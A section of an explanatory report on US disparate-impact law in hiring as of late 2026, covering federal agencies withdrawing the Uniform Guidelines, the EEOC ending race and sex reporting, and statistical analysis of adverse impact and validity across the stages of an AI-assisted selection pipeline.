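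The opinion changes how federal agencies read the law, but National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that it doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* says new federal disparate-impact investigations or lawsuits are unlikely for the foreseeable future, so employers face less risk from the federal government.

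Agencies are now withdrawing the Guidelines one by one. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has removed them from its hiring regulations but still requires selection methods to be job-related. In *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, NT Lakis dates the change to July 31 and expects it to have limited effect on private employers. The Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors has proposed rescinding its copy, according to Littler.

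Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main agency for private employers, has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the National Law Review found that none had yet appeared. The EEOC's version of the Guidelines therefore seems to remain formally in place in early December 2026, although the government no longer defends it. The EEOC notes that Title VII lets it make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Its standards for validating tests were always its interpretation of the law, so courts can continue to reach their own.

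In December, Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the EEOC had also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers. Those reports counted employees rather than applicants, so employers could not have used them to find which stage of a pipeline caused a difference, and still have to keep their own records to do so.

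Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, opposes the retreat in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that automated screens can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that existing civil rights law is one of the few tools available until Congress passes new laws on AI.

### Small groups and many comparisons

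Few people reach the late stages, so the ratios there are unreliable. If a panel accepts 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.80. One more acceptance from the smaller group would raise it to 1.00, and one fewer would lower it to 0.60.

In the running example, the screen, the agent and the panel all have a ratio of 0.84, but the evidence for each is very different.

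| Ratio | Value | z | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screen | 0.84 | 4.3 | 0.78 to 0.91 |
| Agent | 0.84 | 2.3 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Panel | 0.84 | 1.6 | 0.68 to 1.04 |
| Whole pipeline | 0.59 | 3.8 | 0.45 to 0.78 |

The panel's interval includes both equality and a clear violation of the four-fifths rule, so a "not significant" result does not show that the panel has no adverse impact. The cumulative ratio is easier to distinguish from equality in this case because the differences accumulate across stages.

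Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. Even with 30, a significance test can miss a substantial disparity. Suppose 60% of 1,000 applicants from the largest group pass, and 30 people apply from a smaller group. The difference reaches a z of 1.96 only if 12 or fewer of the 30 pass, which means the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.67 or lower. If the true ratio were 0.75, the test would usually miss it.

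When an organisation tests many jobs, groups and stages, some differences will look significant by chance, especially if each test compares groups with whichever one happened to have the highest pass rate. The correction in the 2026 study limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions it flags to 5%. It reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to about 6, but left most of those flagged for adverse impact against Asian applicants.

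An organisation can get more data by combining several months of results for the same job, as long as the model, prompt and cutoff stayed the same. Combining different jobs also increases the sample size, but it can hide differences between groups. It is better to calculate the difference between groups within each job and then average those differences.

### When a stage with adverse impact is also valid

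A stage with adverse impact may still predict performance, but even then the impact may be avoidable. If the screen's corrected validity were 0.40, with the interval of 0.27 to 0.53 calculated earlier, the organisation would have evidence that the scores predict performance. If the interval included zero, the organisation would be rejecting more people from one group without good evidence of any benefit.

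The Guidelines require much of the information such a study needs, including how the employer measured performance, the averages and spreads of the scores, and any correction for range restriction. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential requirements and considers them far more demanding than Title VII. Whatever happens to the Guidelines legally, no one else can check an analyst's correction without the spread of scores.

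A valid score can also exclude more people from one group than their performance would justify. In De Corte and colleagues' data, the cognitive test has a validity of 0.30. Black applicants average 1.00 standard deviation below White applicants on the test but only 0.45 below on later task performance, so much of the gap in scores does not correspond to a gap in performance. A test cutoff that passes 20% of White applicants would pass about 3% of Black applicants. If the employer could select on task performance itself and still accept 20% of White applicants, it would accept about 10% of Black applicants.

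A single validity figure can hide differences between groups in how well a score predicts performance. The organisation can fit a separate regression for each group and check whether applicants with the same score get the same average rating in both. With 106 accepted applicants from group A and 94 from group B, the difference between the two groups' correlations has a standard error of about 0.14, so the organisation could detect only very large differences. If managers rate one group unfairly, this comparison will be misleading no matter how many ratings there are.

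Validity evidence is most useful for comparing designs. In De Corte and colleagues' example, an employer that interviews first and tests second could reverse the order, which would raise the adverse impact ratio from 0.265 to 0.310 and save about $36,000 with almost no change in expected performance. Loosening the test and tightening the interview would raise the ratio to 0.339, but it would cost about $5,000 more than the cheaper design and slightly reduce expected performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counts cost as part of effectiveness, so it would probably not accept this design as an "equally effective" alternative.

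Employers also face legal limits on how they respond to adverse impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the department because the department lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that compares the cost, validity and group ratios of several designs before using any has less need to change the rules after seeing who passed.
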